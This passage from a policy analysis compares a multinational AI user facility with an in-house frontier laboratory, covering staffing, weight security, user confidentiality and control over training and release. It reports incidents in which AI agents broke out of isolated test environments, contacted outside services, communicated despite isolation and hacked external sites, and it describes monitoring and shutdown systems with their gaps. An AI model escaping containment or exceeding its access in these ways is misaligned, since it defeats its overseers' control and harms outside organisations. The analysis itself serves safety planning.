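The blueprint's main example of a talent shortage is Meta, which had plenty of compute and data in 2025 but seemed to struggle to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a critical mass of leading researchers. Meta's management or choice of methods may also have been at fault, and the blueprint does not separate these causes.

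Meta tried to solve the problem with money. In the summer of 2025 the press reported signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received one and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. According to figures from People in AI, cited by the commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

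Andrew Tulloch was one of the researchers who joined Meta and later left. Tulloch first turned down a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion, joined on undisclosed terms a few months later, and announced the departure in September 2026.

Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 per cent, net of departures, according to the same figures. The median researcher had been there for 0.8 years. Rapid growth could explain this without high turnover, since at least 60 per cent of the members of a group that has grown to two and a half times its size within a year must be newcomers.

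By September 2026 Meta had released competitive models again, according to 凤凰网科技, but it had not caught up with the leaders. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The score for Muse Wonder does not cover Muse Wonder Full, Meta's other new model.

Meta's experience fits the blueprint's view that chips are not enough, but it also casts doubt on the proposed remedy. Meta had plenty of chips and could offer far more money than a group of governments, yet researchers left as fast as they arrived. A public laboratory would have to rely on its mission to keep them. That may work better than money for some people, but the blueprint gives no example of a frontier developer that has kept its researchers this way.

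### When AI does part of the research

All of these hiring plans assume that people do most of the research, but that is changing quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In November OpenAI reported that, of the research tasks handed to its agents in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents had completed an estimated 46 per cent without help, up from 23 per cent in March.

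The two percentages measure different things. Anthropic's is a share of all its research and development work, based on ratings by its own models. OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that staff chose to give to agents, and it ranges from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Neither means that a laboratory can do without a quarter or a half of its researchers. If a project needed five of OpenAI's tasks in a row, and each had an independent 46 per cent chance of success, agents working alone would finish it about 2 per cent of the time.

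Anthropic greatly increased both its staff and its use of AI between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Its headcount grew fivefold, according to IT之家. Neely (2026) notes in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that the monthly value of the company's internal Claude use overtook its staff costs, excluding stock, in April. That value is at list prices, so the real cost was presumably lower. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it says it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

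A new laboratory might still try to manage with fewer people and more compute, since agents are already fairly good at watching training runs. Staff account for only about 17 per cent of the 400,000-chip laboratory's yearly budget, so halving their number would let it spend only about 10 per cent more on everything else. The larger benefit would be in recruitment, because 1,500 people are easier to find than 3,000. But the people it could least do without, those who decide which large run is worth the money, are also the hardest to hire.

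If agents make every developer twice as productive, an in-house laboratory that is a year behind gains nothing on the leaders, because they speed up as well. A chemist at a user facility is better off, because the chemist's research goes twice as fast whatever OpenAI is doing.

As AI does more of the research, the case for giving outside users access to strong agents probably grows more than the case for a small in-house laboratory. Agents can write the training code that a biologist or historian never learned to write, so more people could make good use of a facility. The facility would need a budget for these users' AI use, which can be very large, and would have to handle more proposals, since agents can help write those too. Its support engineers would spend less time fixing users' programs and more time helping them check whether an agent's results are right.

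## Protecting model weights and users' work

The more outside researchers and AI agents a user facility lets onto its machines, the more chances there are to steal the files stored there. An in-house laboratory admits fewer people, but its files are usually worth more to a thief.

### What there is to steal, and who might want it

| | User facility | In-house laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing secret if it hosts only open-weight models, apart from users' fine-tuned versions | Its most valuable files |
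| Training methods | Mostly the users' own code | Spread across code, documents and the staff's memories |
| Dangerous findings | Held by users who expect to publish | Held by staff whom it can order to keep quiet |
| Unpublished ideas | Proposals, prompts and partial results from hundreds of outside teams | Mostly its own |

Model weights are large files in known places, which makes them much easier to guard than training methods. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study by the American research institute RAND, some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND counts 44 ways to attack them. Dangerous findings, such as a cheap way to remove a model's refusals, are also harder to guard than weights because they may be only a page long.

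Outside intruders range from amateurs to state intelligence services. Insiders (employees, contractors and, at a facility, users) already have passwords. Member governments fund the institution, but their intelligence services may want a copy of the weights. The host country could send in its police unless a treaty forbids it, as CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France do. Users share storage and chips with one another, and some of them are working on the same question. AI agents are a newer problem. An agent working on a long task may open files or connections that its user never asked it to open.

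### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could manage each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's security company. A system's security level (SL) depends on the strongest attacker it can probably stop.

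| Level | Attacker | Resources behind the attack, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

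Developers don't publish their security levels, so it is hard to say where they stand on this scale now. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, makes the same point and adds that some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Anthropic disclosed more than most when it tightened its security in May 2025. Its new standard aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or insiders who already have access to the systems that handle the weights. That is roughly SL3 without protection against some insiders, though Anthropic may well have improved since.

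Work on SL5, the top security level, is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg reports that a task force is trying to make SL5 something companies can adopt and that another group is developing highly secure clusters. A new institution that promised its members SL5 would be promising a level of security that no developer has publicly shown it can achieve.

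A facility that hosts only open-weight models needs none of this to protect the original weights. It still has to protect its users' work, which the scale doesn't cover.

### The defences and the research they prevent

Vetting is the first safeguard because it determines who gets in. A quick check confirms a person's identity and employer, while a thorough one also covers finances, travel and foreign contacts. If each of the 500 projects in the earlier example had five members, and a thorough check took ten hours, the facility would need 25,000 hours of work, or about 16 full-time staff, which it could afford. Delay is a bigger problem, because it rules out short student projects and quick responses to a new model. Thorough vetting also excludes people whose records nobody can check, such as refugees from a hostile state.

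Vetting can also open up research. Anthropic lets vetted cybersecurity professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Without vetting, the company would presumably have to give everyone the more restricted version.

The user agreement sets out what users may do. It deters people who could lose their careers for breaking it, but it won't deter spies. A badly drafted agreement can therefore block honest research without preventing much theft. If it forbids users to provoke harmful behaviour in a model, for example, safety researchers can't test whether the model's safeguards hold. If it lets the host delay publication, some universities will refuse to sign because they don't accept secret research.

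Hosted access keeps the weights out of users' hands, and a limit on outgoing data makes them harder to steal through the service. Suppose that 12,639 users, CERN's number, may each receive one megabyte of text a day, about two novels' worth, and that the facility blocks all other outgoing traffic:

12,639 × 1 megabyte ≈ 12.6 gigabytes a day

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 12.6 ≈ 79 days

To steal a one-terabyte model, a thief would have to use the whole outgoing connection for 11 weeks without being noticed. The limit on outgoing data does not stop a user from training a smaller model on the larger one's answers, which copies some of the ability without copying the weights.

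The same limit would seriously hinder research on a model's internal states. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers for every fragment of text. At two bytes per number, that is about 4 megabytes for one fragment, or four days' allowance. Researchers would have to analyse the states on the host's machines and download only the results. Hosted access also prevents them from repeating an experiment after the host retires the model, and from changing the model in ways the service doesn't support.

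For stronger protection, users can bring their code and data to a sealed computing environment, which has no internet access and where somebody checks what leaves. Some chips can also encrypt data while they process it, so that even the host's administrators can't read it. Sealing prevents studies of agents that browse the web, as well as any work that depends on live data, such as tracking an epidemic. It also slows ordinary programming, because users have to get every software package approved in advance.

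Isolated computing environments can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts how, in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests and entered real organisations' systems. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads Accenture's cybersecurity business, told the trade magazine CRN that only a true air gap, meaning no network connection at all, would contain such agents. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Anthropic promised better monitoring and stronger containment but did not commit to fully air-gapped testing. An air gap would be a drastic step for a user facility because it would end remote access.

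Users also need protection from each other. The host can give each project its own storage, passwords and, for sensitive work, chips. If each of the 500 projects had a private copy of a large model on eight chips, the copies would occupy 4,000 of the facility's 24,000 chips, and many of those would be idle at any given moment. Strict separation would also stop teams from sharing one copy of a model, the way teams do at NDIF, and make joint work between projects slow to arrange. Even strict separation can fail. METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation communicated with each other even though they were supposed to be isolated.

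For the most sensitive work, the host can require users to come to a supervised room, leave their phones outside and have anything they take home checked. This is the only one of these defences that offers much protection against a user who photographs the screen. It also excludes anyone who can't travel because of teaching, small children or visa problems. Months of daily work on a model are impractical for people who live in another country, so on-site rooms suit a two-week inspection better than a doctoral thesis.

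Finally, logging lets the host find out who did what. A complete log of prompts can reveal a user slowly extracting dangerous information through innocent-looking questions. But the log also holds every user's unpublished ideas in one place, which makes it a target too. Companies with trade secrets will avoid a facility that keeps such a log, and so will hospitals whose patients have not agreed to have their data logged.

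A facility can monitor for misuse without storing everything. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines automated checks for misuse with zero data retention. A facility could offer something similar to users with confidential data, but investigators would have little evidence if they learned of a theft months later.

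### Is a closed laboratory safer?

A closed laboratory has fewer people to vet than a facility, and this does help. How much it helps depends on how many of them can reach the weights. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in 1,000 would steal the weights if they could, and that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. The chance that a group of n people includes at least one thief is then:

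1 − 0.999ⁿ

| People who can reach the weights | Chance of at least one thief |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 3,000, the staff of CFG's proposed laboratory | 95% |
| 12,639, CERN's number of users | Over 99.9% |

A user facility where only 50 administrators can reach the weights would be much safer by this measure than a closed laboratory where all 3,000 employees can. But a laboratory's developers need to work with the weights every day, so the laboratory will struggle to limit access to 50 people. The laboratory's weights may also attract attackers who would not bother with a facility full of downloadable models.

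The measure works less well for training methods, because colleagues have to discuss them. Google, which is as closed as any AI company, lost documents to one of its engineers. Prosecutors said the engineer had moved over 14,000 files to a personal account in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. To avoid Google's monitoring, the engineer pasted text and diagrams into a note-taking program and then exported them. The defence disputed that the documents were secrets, but a jury convicted the engineer in January 2026.

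On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper in the back of a conference room television. The FBI arrested an engineer nine days later, and the case is still before the courts. According to the complaint, as summarised in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although the engineer did not have permission to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one, which recorded the engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

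The engineer, a Saudi citizen who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, pleaded not guilty in November to the single charge of intercepting oral communications. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, prosecutors said that the engineer had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for the family, and that the Saudi government had originally paid for the spouse's and child's tickets. They said that after the arrest, a member of the Saudi military booked the spouse and child on another flight. The defence replied that this person was a relative by marriage, and that the spouse had left because of a visa problem and planned to return.

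If the accusation is true, the plan required only a staff badge and a room where executives talked, not access to the weights. Nearly every laboratory has such badges and rooms.

Closed laboratories also buy software from other companies. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier, reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours through business software from outside suppliers. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that, according to Cathedral, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

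Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It also said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' software, so the 12 hours may not cover the whole effort. According to Anthropic, its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

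The two companies still disagree about what the test showed and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post and thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

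Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces earlier unauthorised use of a restricted Anthropic model to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI developers. Mercor's breach followed one at LiteLLM, a software supplier.

None of these reports describes the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is consistent with the view that closed laboratories guard weights fairly well, though a successful thief would be unlikely to disclose the theft. The laboratories did much worse at protecting conversations and documents, which contain their methods. A user facility with the same suppliers would be just as exposed, and it would also have to protect its users' secrets.

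Cathedral's test also suggests that RAND's scale is becoming outdated. The 2024 levels rate attackers by their people, time and money, and AI agents reduce how much of each an attack needs. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that an unnamed Trump administration official drew a similar conclusion, arguing that if a brand-new start-up could do this, China might not be far behind. An institution that designs its defences for SL3 should probably assume that attackers with SL2 budgets will soon be able to test them.

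### Who else can use a user's ideas

In September 2026 Koukoulopoulos argued that unpublished research is sensitive data. A mathematician who asks a model for help may type in the central idea of a proof that is months from completion. If the company trains on that conversation, or lets its own agents read it, its next model might finish the proof first. Koukoulopoulos therefore wants "strong guarantees" that such material cannot reach systems that might reproduce or build on it.

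Koukoulopoulos points to disputes over two recent results, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (a famous question about the equations of fluid flow) and a result about non-sofic groups, which belong to abstract algebra. In these cases, Koukoulopoulos says, the possibility of reuse was enough to damage researchers' trust, so the argument does not depend on proof that a company has reused anyone's work. People who don't trust a system will keep their best ideas out of it, and then it is not much use to them.

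Confidentiality protects work only until publication, so no rule about prompts would have prevented another case that Koukoulopoulos describes. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann spent two years on the first improvement in over a decade to a record on gaps between prime numbers, and AI-assisted efforts surpassed her result within days.

A user facility can protect its users' work most simply by running open-weight models on its own machines and employing no competing researchers, so that nobody there has much reason to read the prompts. But Koukoulopoulos wants frontier models, and a facility that buys access to them from a company must either send its users' prompts to that company or persuade it to run the model on the facility's machines.

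A hybrid institution could host its own frontier model, but its in-house teams would have the motive and the opportunity to use what users type. It could deal with much of the problem by storing users' work where those teams can't read it and banning its use in training. An outside auditor could check that the ban was followed if the laboratory kept a full record of its training data. Users could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each draft, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but can later prove that the draft existed on the date of deposit.

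This would let a hybrid assure users fairly convincingly that it hadn't trained on their prompts. But its own researchers might still reach a user's result first, either by having the same idea independently or by hearing about it in conversation. The institution could bar in-house teams from any question in a current user proposal, but then users could reserve whole fields by proposing to work on them. It seems more practical to keep staff who review proposals or investigate suspicious prompts out of in-house research on the same subject for about a year.

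Proposals can leak ideas before anyone uses a model. Under the UK's distributed peer review, some of the rivals who read a proposal can use what they learn from it. A facility with strict rules on prompts should also let applicants put the most sensitive details in an annex that only its staff and outside reviewers can see.

### Eligibility by nationality

For frontier AI, member governments may be unwilling to accept the American rule that a user facility is open to every nationality. CERN's break with Russia shows that even a physics laboratory may not stay fully open.

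CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia on 30 November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Around 500 researchers at Russian institutes lost access. The rule was based on employer rather than nationality, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could keep working at CERN. CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based in Russia. Critics thought the break punished scientists for their government's actions, while supporters thought CERN could not continue normal cooperation with a state that had invaded its neighbour.

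A rule based on employers is easier to defend than one based on nationality, because it doesn't treat people as suspects for where they were born. It also suits sanctions, which are meant to pressure a state's institutions. It works less well against theft, since an intelligence service can also recruit someone at a German university.

Nationality is a poor guide to that risk as well. A ban on Saudi citizens would have kept out the engineer accused in San Francisco, along with every other Saudi researcher, but it would not stop a spy from a member state. Governments may insist on such rules anyway. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even within the United States. CERN's users include hundreds from institutes in China, and the United States and its allies seem very unlikely to accept a similar number at a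 facility with secret weights.

The conflict is smaller if the strict rules apply only to the projects that need them, as the security tiers in the Centre for Future Generations' design intend. A chemist of any nationality who queries an open-weight model poses little risk, so the institution can limit nationality checks to work with secret weights and dangerous findings. It can tell its members openly that the restricted part is not a user facility in the American sense.

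The institution also needs rules for what happens when a country leaves or is excluded by its partners. CERN's Council announced in June 2022 that it intended to end its agreement with Russia, which gave the collaborations more than two years to transfer Russian teams' work on the detectors to others. An AI institution could not safely give that much notice to users who could copy its weights. If it provided only hosted access, it could close their accounts the same day, but it would then have to decide whether to return their data and the models they had fine-tuned.

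## Who controls what is trained and released

A user facility has most of its power early, while a project still needs its machines. Closing a user's account ends access to hosted models, but it does not recover a model that the user has trained and moved elsewhere. An in-house laboratory controls a model until it gives away the weights. If it offers only hosted access, it can withdraw the model even after release.

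### From approval to release

| Decision | User facility | In-house laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a project | Reviewers recommend, and the facility accepts or refuses | The leadership |
| Setting its compute | The facility grants a fixed allocation | The head of research, who can change it at any time |
| Starting a large training run | The user, within the allocation | The leadership |
| Stopping a run | The facility, but only on its own machines | The laboratory |
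| Releasing the model | The user, unless the access agreement forbids it | The leadership |
| Withdrawing it later | Nobody, once the weights are out | The laboratory, if it has kept the weights |

A facility can control a project by granting its compute in stages. Suppose a team wants a million chip-hours to train a biology model. The facility could grant 100,000 for small versions, have the team test them for dangerous abilities, and grant the rest only if the results are acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing this kind of work before the final training run, when it is least burdensome. The facility could also keep the finished weights on its machines until a reviewer has tested them.

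These conditions have gaps. A small version may lack an ability that appears in the large one, and compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists specialised models that have dangerous abilities but need little compute as one of the limits of control through compute. A team that dislikes the conditions can also move to a commercial cloud. Once a team has left with the weights, the facility can bar it from future calls and complain to its employer, but cannot control who gets the model.

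In an in-house laboratory, the same managers approve the first experiment and the final release, with no handover in between. They also judge whether their own work is safe enough to continue, usually after spending a lot of money on it.

### One company's chain of command

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how a single operator decides what to train and release. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

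During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. It treats giving staff access to a model as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before staff get access, testers check whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and they replay records of past programming work to see how it behaves. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes results, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

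Management makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had used this power to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July, and there was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing at that threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

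*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the August improvements were not enough. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a gap in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. It also decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (千龙网, 2026).

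OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that now stops research jobs, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. Every job has an identification number, which the monitoring system sends to Control Room when it finds a problem. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their programs.

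The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In September, up to 2 hours and 48 minutes passed between the agent's first contact with the chatbot and the end of the job, and nearly all of that time came after a person had begun to look. A faster switch would have made little difference unless the staff had also decided faster.

The reviews also depend heavily on judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration.

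### The same power over 500 outside projects

A facility could copy this design for the models it hosts, because every request already passes through its own software. On raw compute, users run their own programs, which need not include a permission check, so the facility would instead have to stop jobs through the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to them, or cut their network connection. In both cases it would need a register that links each job to a project and to a person it can call at night.

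Monitoring is the expensive part. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the models being monitored, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. If the 24,000-chip machine in the earlier example did nothing but run hosted models, monitoring at that rate would take up 4,000 chips and leave 20,000 for users. Those 4,000 chips are a sixth of the machine and account for about €53 million of its yearly cost. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take 10 to 12 staff and cost about €1.2 million a year.

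Those people would mostly deal with false alarms. If the 500 projects ran 10,000 jobs a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless job in 1,000, it would raise ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. Safety researchers who deliberately train badly behaved models would add many more, so the facility should ask applicants to state in their proposals what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

The table below shows the cost of a mistaken halt at the earlier rate of €1.80 per chip-hour, with 85 per cent of the chips busy. The first two rows use the two and a half hours that OpenAI's staff needed in September, and the last uses the 11 days of the pause.

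| Mistaken halt | Chip-hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One average project, 2.5 hours | 100 | €180 |
| Whole machine, 2.5 hours | 51,000 | €92,000 |
| Whole machine, 11 days | 5.4 million | €9.7 million |

The monitor could automatically stop a single project on suspicion and leave a person to check afterwards, since ten mistaken stops a day would cost less than €700,000 a year. The director, or a deputy when the director is unavailable, should decide whether to halt the whole machine.

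The table leaves out some losses. If users' programs save their progress every three hours, a halt that kills the jobs loses an average of an hour and a half of work. Across the whole machine, that loss comes to about €55,000, even if the halt lasts only a minute, so the facility should be able to freeze jobs as well as end them. An 11-day halt would take 12 per cent of the time from a team with a three-month grant, and the team might miss a conference deadline or be unable to finish before a student's contract ends.

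Refusing every request when the control system fails is also harder on a facility than on an in-house laboratory. A control system that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, which would cost users about €320,000 in chip time even if there were no incidents. That cost seems justified for hosted models with dangerous abilities, but not for a climate model.

千龙网 reported that OpenAI's September pause affected only its internal work, while ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. Most of the disruption therefore fell on the company that made the decision. At a facility, a general halt would interrupt the work of hundreds of teams that had done nothing wrong, and a director who expects their complaints may wait too long to order one. Reserving 3 per cent of the year's chip-hours would be enough to replace the time all teams lost in one 11-day halt, which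 might make the director less reluctant.

### Does concentrating development make safety cheaper?

One argument for a joint laboratory is that a single developer is easier to keep safe than several. Sastry and colleagues write that concentrating much of frontier development in one international institution may be a relatively efficient way to ensure safety and security if each additional developer brings large upfront risks. They add that they are not claiming the argument definitely holds.

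The events of 2026 give the condition some support. OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models could get out of test environments, and each made its own repairs. A single project could have found and fixed the problem once. According to 千龙网, Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test records and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

But only part of the cost of safety is a fixed cost per developer. If n developers each spend F on things like isolated environments and test suites, and together spend R on running models, then with monitoring at 20 per cent:

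total safety cost = n × F + 0.2 × R

Suppose five developers each have fixed safety costs of €200 million and together spend another €1 billion on monitoring their models, for a total of €2 billion. One developer doing all the same work would spend €1.2 billion. The €800 million saving comes entirely from fixed costs, since monitoring would cost the same.

If each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one such accident is 23 per cent with five developers and 5 per cent with one. However, a single project would have all the chips and the strongest models, so an accident there could be much worse.

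The same arithmetic favours having several developers when the aim is to discover something. If each has a 30 per cent chance of solving a safety problem, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83 per cent. Sastry and colleagues raise the counterargument that parallel work on safety may lead to faster innovation, some of which institutions then share. One laboratory could fund five competing teams, but they would have the same leaders, and leaders who are sure that one team has the right approach tend to cut the other four.

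Others disagree about how much concentration helps. Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, expects that training at one cluster with several decision-makers would probably be safer and less prone to misuse. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare today's lightly regulated companies with a single American national project. They judge that the national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, leave the risk of losing control of AI high, and raise the risk of war from medium to high. They rated one country racing to dominate, so the ratings do not transfer directly to a laboratory with many members, but the ratings suggest that central control is better at keeping models away from criminals than at making the models trustworthy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a project with too little caution or security could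 harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

### A new laboratory may just add a competitor

The argument for concentration depends on development becoming concentrated. If a group of governments founds a laboratory while every existing developer continues, the number of developers goes up by one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a global project as one way to resume development after an international halt, and assumes that everyone outside the project remains restricted.

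That condition does not hold now. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, but President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on thresholds they may pass only with adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal does not yet say where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it. The summary also reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, and its statement that its own pause hurt its competitive position.

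How much harm one more competitor does depends on how capable it is. A laboratory two years behind the frontier puts little pressure on the leaders, although it is still another place where an accident can happen. If it catches up, its rivals have a new reason to hurry. The objection is therefore strongest against a laboratory that succeeds. Belfield similarly argues that other states might respond to a national project by racing and taking shortcuts on safety.

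One decent reply is that a public laboratory with no customers can stop more easily than a company, provided that its members did not found it to catch up with the United States, which seems to be what most European governments want. Another, which Sastry and colleagues suggest, is that a joint project could make a race between rival states less intense if they belong to it. Each state would raise its investment step by step as the others did, and the more a country puts into the shared project, the less likely it is to be hiding another of the same size. This works only if the rivals join, and no funded plan includes both the United States and China.

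The objection largely does not apply to a user facility, because most of its users cannot train a frontier model with the compute they get. Such a facility would add competitors only if it gave a few teams very large allocations.

### What outsiders can find that staff cannot

Advocates of user access argue that outside researchers provide scrutiny that a laboratory's staff cannot. There is evidence for and against this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's staff began using a model built for long tasks, they found failures that the company's tests had missed, and the company paused access. So employees can find serious faults in their employer's model and get the company to act on them.

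But the public learned some things only from outsiders. Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote about it. Staff who lose an argument can also leave, and the laboratory then judges its work without them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a report that several senior alignment researchers and the head of ethics had left the company.

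Outsiders try things that a laboratory's own testers didn't think of, and they don't need a manager's permission to publish. These are better reasons for giving outsiders access than their numbers, which help only up to a point. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a hundred testers who each hold 100 conversations have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, whereas 12,639 users with ten conversations each have about a 72 per cent chance. But a laboratory can generate a million test conversations automatically.

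This independence is easy to lose. OpenAI invited METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, to assess how its models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. An evaluator who wants another invitation has some reason to soften its criticism, and so does a facility user who needs a second allocation. Government review in the United States is voluntary and its details are not public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so it is not a substitute for independent evaluation. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself has asked governments to strengthen public testing before release and support independent assessments.

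An institution could protect its critics by setting aside compute for outside evaluators, chosen by a committee that the laboratory does not appoint. The evaluators would need access to models still in training, because people with a stake in the important decisions have already made them by the time a model is released. They would also need the right to publish their findings after a fixed delay, say 90 days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

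### The Centre for Future Generations' boards

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of command for the European laboratory that CFG proposes. A programme starts with a director on probation, who spends three months refining the plan and defending it before a panel of independent experts. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institution's leadership decides whether to approve the programme. If it does, it also assigns a security tier. Upper-tier programmes almost always go to in-house teams, while most lower-tier programmes work through networks of outside partners.

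Three boards stand outside the management:

- The Member Representative Board has one political representative per country and possibly one from the European Commission. It appoints and can replace the Executive Director, sets the terms of membership and approves major decisions on scaling up and releasing models.
- The Mission Alignment Board audits whether the institution is keeping to its purpose and publishes part of what it finds. It also advises on which programmes to start.
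- The Scaling and Deployment Board consists of independent experts who advise on training larger models and on releasing them. It helps to write the safety and security rules and audits how well the institution follows them.

The expert boards can warn and publish, but the member states decide whether to approve a major release. That is defensible for a publicly funded body, and Petropoulos and colleagues prefer open political control to hidden influence. However, the Scaling and Deployment Board would audit rules that it had helped to write and for which it shared daily responsibility. It would be better to give that audit to the Mission Alignment Board.

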